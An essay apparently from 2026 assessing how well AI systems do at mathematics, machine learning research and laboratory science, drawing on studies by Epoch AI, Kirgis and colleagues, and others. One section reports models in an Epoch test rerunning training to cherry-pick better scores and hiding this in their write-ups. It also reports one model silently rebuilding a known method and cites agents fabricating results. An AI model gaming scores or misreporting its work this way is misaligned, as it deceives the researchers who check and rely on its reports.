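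Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in October and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Professional forecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 percent by September. This is a reason to be careful with confident claims that AI won't soon do some particular kind of mathematics, but it is weaker evidence about skills where nobody can check answers automatically.

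### How far the results are superhuman

All the results in the table are superhuman in the weakest sense, which is that no person had reached them before. Generations of capable people had tried to solve most of these problems.

It is harder to establish whether AI reliably beats the best individual mathematicians, because nobody has compared them on the same unsolved problems. The record also omits an unknown number of failures. OpenAI's agents started on every open Millennium problem and solved one, although their managers moved them off the others. Claude failed at the Riemann hypothesis three months before it succeeded with Alpöge. But even the best mathematicians almost always go their whole careers without solving such a problem. No individual has ever settled major questions in fluid dynamics, number theory and complexity theory within three months. On precisely stated problems, the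 systems that Anthropic and OpenAI can run at full scale now appear to prove theorems better than any individual.

An ordinary user may not get the same performance. OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes with an unreleased model and several million dollars of computing, and Alpöge is an expert number theorist. But VentureBeat reports that a 16-year-old student solved some open problems in combinatorics with an AI pipeline she ran from her laptop. Costs should also fall. If they fall fourfold each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a $4 million computation would cost about $1,000 in six years.

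The strongest meaning of "superhuman" requires an AI to outdo a whole field, and the evidence for that is mixed. If 10,000 agents worked for all 88 hours, and each did as much in an hour as a person does, the Navier–Stokes proof took about 440 person-years of full-time work. Specialists in fluid equations have probably put in far more than that since 1934. But they also worked on many other questions, and the agents started from what those specialists had learned. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the problem's official description, calls Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. An AI that outdid the field wouldn't need its latest ideas, or would have found them itself. An AI that outdid the field only in mathematics would still fall short of ASI.

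### What proofs leave to people

David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, argued in April that proofs were often not the hard part of a mathematician's job. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) gives an example from his own research. One of his best theorems was easy to state and prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it ought to be true and finding definitions that made it simple to express. He later used one of those definitions to settle a well-known conjecture. The profession rewarded him for the proof, although he considers the definitions the better work.

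The quasi-Riemann proof complicates this argument. Mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts, but Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas." Some problems that seem to need new concepts may only need an unusually thorough search through old ones. The proof doesn't show that AI can invent a useful theory, but expecting a hard problem to require new theory is no longer a good enough reason to think AI can't solve it. The Riemann proof may challenge the argument more strongly, since the Lean and Mathlib communities expect mathematicians to find new ideas in it.

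In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), Mark Braverman of Princeton University emphasizes the choice of questions. He argues that almost no true theorem has a direct use, so a theorem's importance comes from the value people give it. Mathematicians used to judge much of that value by difficulty, because a proof that nobody else could find was obviously impressive. Now that machines produce proofs easily, mathematicians have to decide openly what they care about. He doesn't consider this moving the goalposts in bad faith, just as nobody would blame appraisers for lowering the price of gold once someone learned to make it.

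Braverman accepts that AI can help propose and evaluate questions, but he claims that a machine can't decide what matters to people. That is true in the sense that nobody else can decide what a person enjoys. But a streaming service can predict what its customers like well enough to choose most of what they watch. Similarly, if an AI could reliably pick questions that mathematicians later came to value, it would be doing much of the work of choosing, even if people kept the final say. Researchers could test for this ability by asking a model to rank new problems and comparing its ranking with experts' opinions some years later.

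Tao expects mathematicians' work to shift toward understanding. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), based on his July lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, he argues that the profession should put less emphasis on being first to prove something and more on digesting proofs. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) summarizes the stages he describes, which are generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it, publishing it and working it into the body of knowledge that later generations learn. At the last stage, a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof." Tao thought AI was already strong at generating proofs and improving quickly at verifying them, while the later stages still needed sustained human involvement.

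The Riemann proof shows how far apart those stages can now be. It passed verification within a day, yet the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said afterward that "we don't even know why the theorem is true." But AI is already helping with the later stages. Claude helped shorten the proof, and Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, is writing a readable guide to it with Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. Two days after the announcement, the guide was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove. Tao, by contrast, explained the Jacobian counterexample in full in one blog post.

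## How well AI does in machine learning research and experimental science

Volunteers verified Alpöge and Claude's proof of the full Riemann hypothesis in a day because Lean could check every step. No program can check in the same way whether a new drug or a new method of training AI models works. Someone has to run the experiment, make sure it tested the right thing, and judge whether the result matters.

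Scientists usually judge research by peer review, which is a poor test of an AI's work. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of the papers, and that a new committee would have rejected about half of the accepted ones. Developers can also generate papers cheaply, submit many, and announce only the acceptances. AI reviewers are no more reliable, because a paper can look sound even if nobody ran its experiments as described. *Into the Unknown* (2026) cites a benchmark in which coding agents fabricated or invalidated results in about 80 percent of tasks.

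### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested whether models could find a solution to a research problem as good as the one people had recently found. The problem concerned *post-training*, in which developers improve a model that has already learned to predict text. The human solution, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each got 3,000 hours on GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and had to beat a strong existing method.

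A model that matched SDPO's improvement over the existing method would score 100 percent. Sol scored 35 percent on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. Epoch reduced the score to 15 percent after accounting for the slowdown and counting only the part of the gain within the task's scope. Sol seems to have achieved that 15 percent by copying techniques it already had access to. Epoch gives Fable 5's score as 2 percent in its full report, while Owen and Bye write in their summary of the report that Fable 5's method failed to improve performance.

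Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. When the models stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even though nothing has improved. The models' reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up left them out. An expert therefore had to check everything, which offset some of the time saved.

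Epoch also tried two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which did better but still didn't match SDPO. Their scores are harder to interpret because their training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without saying so, and it searched the starting code for the abbreviation, so its score is weak evidence that it can invent methods of its own. Fable 5.1 started to build SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. The models' failure to match a method they probably knew is more informative, because it suggests they have trouble carrying out ideas as well as having them.

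This is a single problem, and Epoch chose one that people had solved. Published papers rarely mention the researchers who tried the same problem and failed. Owen and Bye don't report how human experts did with the same 3,000 hours, so the 15 percent figure is a comparison with one successful team. A typical researcher might not have matched SDPO either.

### Questions graded by the original researchers

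Epoch's models had a score to raise, but many research questions don't come with one. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for analyzing tables is getting data unlike its training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and additional money for GPUs. The original papers' authors then reviewed the results as if they were NeurIPS submissions.

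The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. One of them, Viet Nguyen, objected that an agent had made "a huge leap" in concluding that no signal could work after trying a few that didn't.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix one bug in the harness, but otherwise they only extended the deadline and asked for a more readable draft. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors.

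The agents did badly at deciding what to do next. Their first ideas resembled those of the original researchers, but the agents dropped these ideas after tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Neither agent spent half of its budget for the model. An AI reviewer rejected every draft, often for the same faults that the human reviewers later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

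The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. That could have lowered the agents' scores by a point or two, but it doesn't explain why the agents drew conclusions that their experiments didn't support. The larger weakness is that there were only two papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw nearly all the same failures. They haven't published results for Astra or any version of Fable.

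### Beating published methods on small experiments

In *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists*, Lu, Konan and Liu (2026) report much better results. They built Scientist World, a collection of 1,000 research tasks, each based on a published AI paper. Agents selected the papers from about 125,000 without human review. For each paper, the agents reproduced the method, often on a smaller scale, and wrote a task with fixed rules, such as a limit on model size. The score to beat was the reproduced method's score. Half of the scoring was hidden to catch solutions that worked only on the visible half.

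Lu and colleagues tested AI models on ten of these tasks in two modes. In "improve" mode, a model received the paper's method and tried to improve it, and it succeeded in 84 percent of attempts. In "innovate" mode, it received only the problem and had to design its own method, which beat the paper's in 74 percent of attempts.

The models that were best at improving were not always best at designing. Fable 5 ranked first at improving, while Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 took the top two places at designing, followed by the open model GLM 5.2. Lu and colleagues conclude that improving and designing are related but distinct abilities. This is plausible, but with only ten tasks, some of the difference in ranking may be due to luck.

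Fable 5 did well here but gained almost nothing in Epoch's test, most likely because Scientist World set an easier standard to meet. Its builders needed a median of 0.4 GPU-hours per paper to create a task, and Lu and colleagues chose ten of the tasks that needed less compute. The human researchers had developed their methods for full-sized experiments, whereas the AI models could tune theirs to the small version. Some models may also have been trained on the papers, as Astra probably was on the one about SDPO.

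Lu and colleagues write that AI can "surpass the human researchers 74% of the time," but their evidence supports only the narrower claim that AI usually beats a small-scale copy of a published method when it has a score to aim for. This is still useful, because much of machine learning consists of raising scores. But someone had already chosen the question and decided what would count as progress, and the agents in the other study failed at those tasks.

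### OpenAI's automated research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to build an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). On 6 September 2026 the company said it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's target for the automated researcher is now March 2028.

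OpenAI's published evidence covers shorter tasks. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An intern also needs help, so this doesn't contradict the claim, but it doesn't show how often the system finishes several days' work. No outside organization appears to have tested it. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) notes that the company judged success by its own metrics.

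The definition is modest enough that OpenAI may well have met it. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did days of engineering work with almost no help, but failed at decisions that an intern's supervisor would normally make.

OpenAI also reported 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every day of human work in its research organization. Kahn describes this as three days of research output, but OpenAI measured how long the agents ran, including any time they spent on work that produced nothing useful. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* more carefully describes the figure as a measure of how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

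Google DeepMind's safety framework has one threshold for automating machine learning research and another for accelerating it. FutureSearch notes that the company lists both as "not reached" for its model Gemini 4 Argon.

### Writing the code and doing the research

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. *Automating AI Research* (2026), published in Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, argues that this automates a major component of AI research and speeds up everyone who works on it. But coding is only one part of research. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the work into more than sixty tasks in six categories, and writing code belongs mainly to one of them, building. The others are deciding what to work on, designing, running, analyzing and communicating.

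OpenAI used these categories to sort the text that its researchers' agents produced. Every kind of work grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning still made up a minimal share of the text. People set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

In July 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a short prompt. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol identified the training settings, selected the GPUs and ran the training script. This saved researchers weeks, but Sol did far worse on Epoch's test, which required it to invent a training process rather than run one.

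Inventions can also differ in depth. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI system that sped up a piece of GPU code used in AlphaFold by more than 15 percent over the best human versions. The engineers who set the task said its strategy was "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". By contrast, people invented Muon, a new way of adjusting a model during training, which cut a small language model's training time by 21 percent. The percentages are similar, but researchers can use Muon to train other models, while the faster code does one calculation.

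Faster coding speeds up research only as far as the other steps allow. If coding takes up a fraction *p* of the work and AI makes it *s* times faster, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. This is Amdahl's law. If coding is 40 percent of the work and AI makes it a hundred times faster, the project goes only about 1.7 times faster. Kapoor and Narayanan, two of the researchers who worked with Kirgis, use the law in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* to argue that explosive progress is unlikely while slow steps remain. They acknowledge that they are known for taking this side of the debate. The law itself isn't in doubt, but nobody knows how much of AI research will stay slow.

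### Experiments outside the computer

Scores rose much more on some scientific benchmarks than on others when OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra. The scores are percentages that OpenAI reported itself.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics) | 83.0 | 97.6 |
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific computing) | 22.4 | 64.6 |
| GeneBench Pro (genetics) | 32.3 | 37.1 |
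| MedChemBench (medicinal chemistry) | 47.4 | 49.3 |
| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 59.9 | 60.3 |

The table shows that a model can improve greatly at scientific computing and hardly at all in the life sciences. Because the benchmarks differ in difficulty, the scores don't establish that Astra is worse at biology than at mathematics. None of these benchmarks requires the model to make a discovery in a laboratory.

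Real experiments add delays that a better model can't remove. Claude's agents found the enzyme system in 21 hours of searching, but biologists still have to work out in the laboratory what it does. Some laboratories now connect AI to robots that carry out the experiments it plans. Jedlička (2026) calls these setups hybrid experimental systems in *Quo Vadis?*. Robots can work all night and run many tests in parallel, but they can't make cells grow faster.

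Drug trials are slower still. Insilico Medicine used generative AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. Like other new drugs, it first had to go through smaller trials for safety and early signs of benefit. On 9 September 2026, the first patient received a dose in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before a company applies for approval. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), the company calls the trial the first Phase 3 test of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

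Scarring gets worse over months and years, so doctors have to follow patients for a long time to see whether the drug slows it. A better AI could design the next molecule sooner, but that wouldn't shorten the wait. If, hypothetically, a drug took four years to discover and eight to test, an AI that discovered it instantly would cut the total from twelve years to eight. AI could save more time by picking drugs that are less likely to fail in trials, but rentosertib entering Phase 3 is very weak evidence that AI can do this, because rentosertib is only one drug and could still fail.

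Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, looked for AI's effect on science in more than a million papers from 2004 to 2024. They counted a paper as creative if it was novel and widely cited. Papers that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity, depending on the measure. This is a large difference, since the average paper has about a 10% chance of ranking there.

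Researchers who applied an existing AI tool tended to combine existing knowledge in unusual ways, while those who adapted AI to their own problem were more likely to introduce new terms, which Ding and colleagues treat as a sign of new concepts.

These are correlations, and AI may not have caused the difference. Teams that use AI may have more money or more talented members, and papers about a fashionable method attract citations anyway. The study also mostly predates AI agents. It measures what people achieved with AI, so it provides little evidence about whether AI can do science by itself.

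### Why a model can meet one standard and fail the other

If a model proves a theorem in only one of every thousand independent tries, 10,000 tries will almost certainly include a correct proof, which Lean can identify. The research standard therefore depends on a system's best results, while the average-human standard depends on its typical results.

Making many attempts helps much less when the judge makes mistakes. The proof checker Lean would accept no false proofs, but NeurIPS committees disagree often enough to show that expert reviewers are far from perfect. As a made-up example, suppose 10 of 10,000 results are good, and a reviewer accepts 90 percent of good results and 5 percent of bad ones. The reviewer will accept 9 good results and about 500 bad ones, so fewer than 2 percent of the accepted results will be good.

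Mathematics also gives faster feedback than laboratory science. A model testing one idea at a time can test about half a million in a year if each takes a minute, but only 52 if each takes a week in the laboratory. It can run experiments in parallel, but each one requires materials and equipment.

Quick checking probably helps in training too. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. A correct proof can earn a reward almost immediately. Lu and colleagues found that experimental results can also teach a model to have better research ideas. They trained a small model on records of earlier attempts and then rewarded ideas that had worked in experiments. On ten new papers, the median score of its ideas rose from 41 to 106, where zero means matching the paper's method and 100 is the typical size of the leading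 models' gains or losses. A larger model carried out all the ideas, so the improvement came from the ideas.

That is evidence that training on checkable problems works when researchers can measure success, but the idea that it explains most of AI's lead in mathematics is conjecture. Testing this idea would require training similar models with and without such problems and comparing their research. No laboratory appears to have published such a comparison.

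Judgment about what matters is harder to reward, because its value may not be clear for years. Kirgis and colleagues have direct evidence that agents lacked it on two projects, but they disagree about whether the cause was poor judgment, a lack of creativity or an inability to abandon an early idea.

Proving a theorem doesn't require good eyesight or steady performance at routine work. The visual errors and inconsistent answers that Kelly and colleagues measured hardly matter in pure mathematics, though they count heavily against a model on the average-human standard. They also matter in laboratory work, where a scientist who misreads a gel or mislabels a sample may ruin the experiment. Most adults never make a research discovery, so a model could be as reliable as a typical adult at every ordinary task and never make one either.

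Nobody knows how long AI will struggle with research whose results a proof checker can't verify. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that training on tasks with checkable answers will produce broad research ability. Mathematicians had similar doubts about problems that seemed to need new concepts, and some of those doubts turned out to be wrong. Progress depends heavily on whether AI can learn to judge research reliably, because developers could then reward models in training based on its judgments. The AI reviewer that Kirgis and colleagues used correctly rejected every draft, but all the drafts were bad, so it may have detected their faults or it may reject everything. Testing it on a mixture of good and bad papers would show which.
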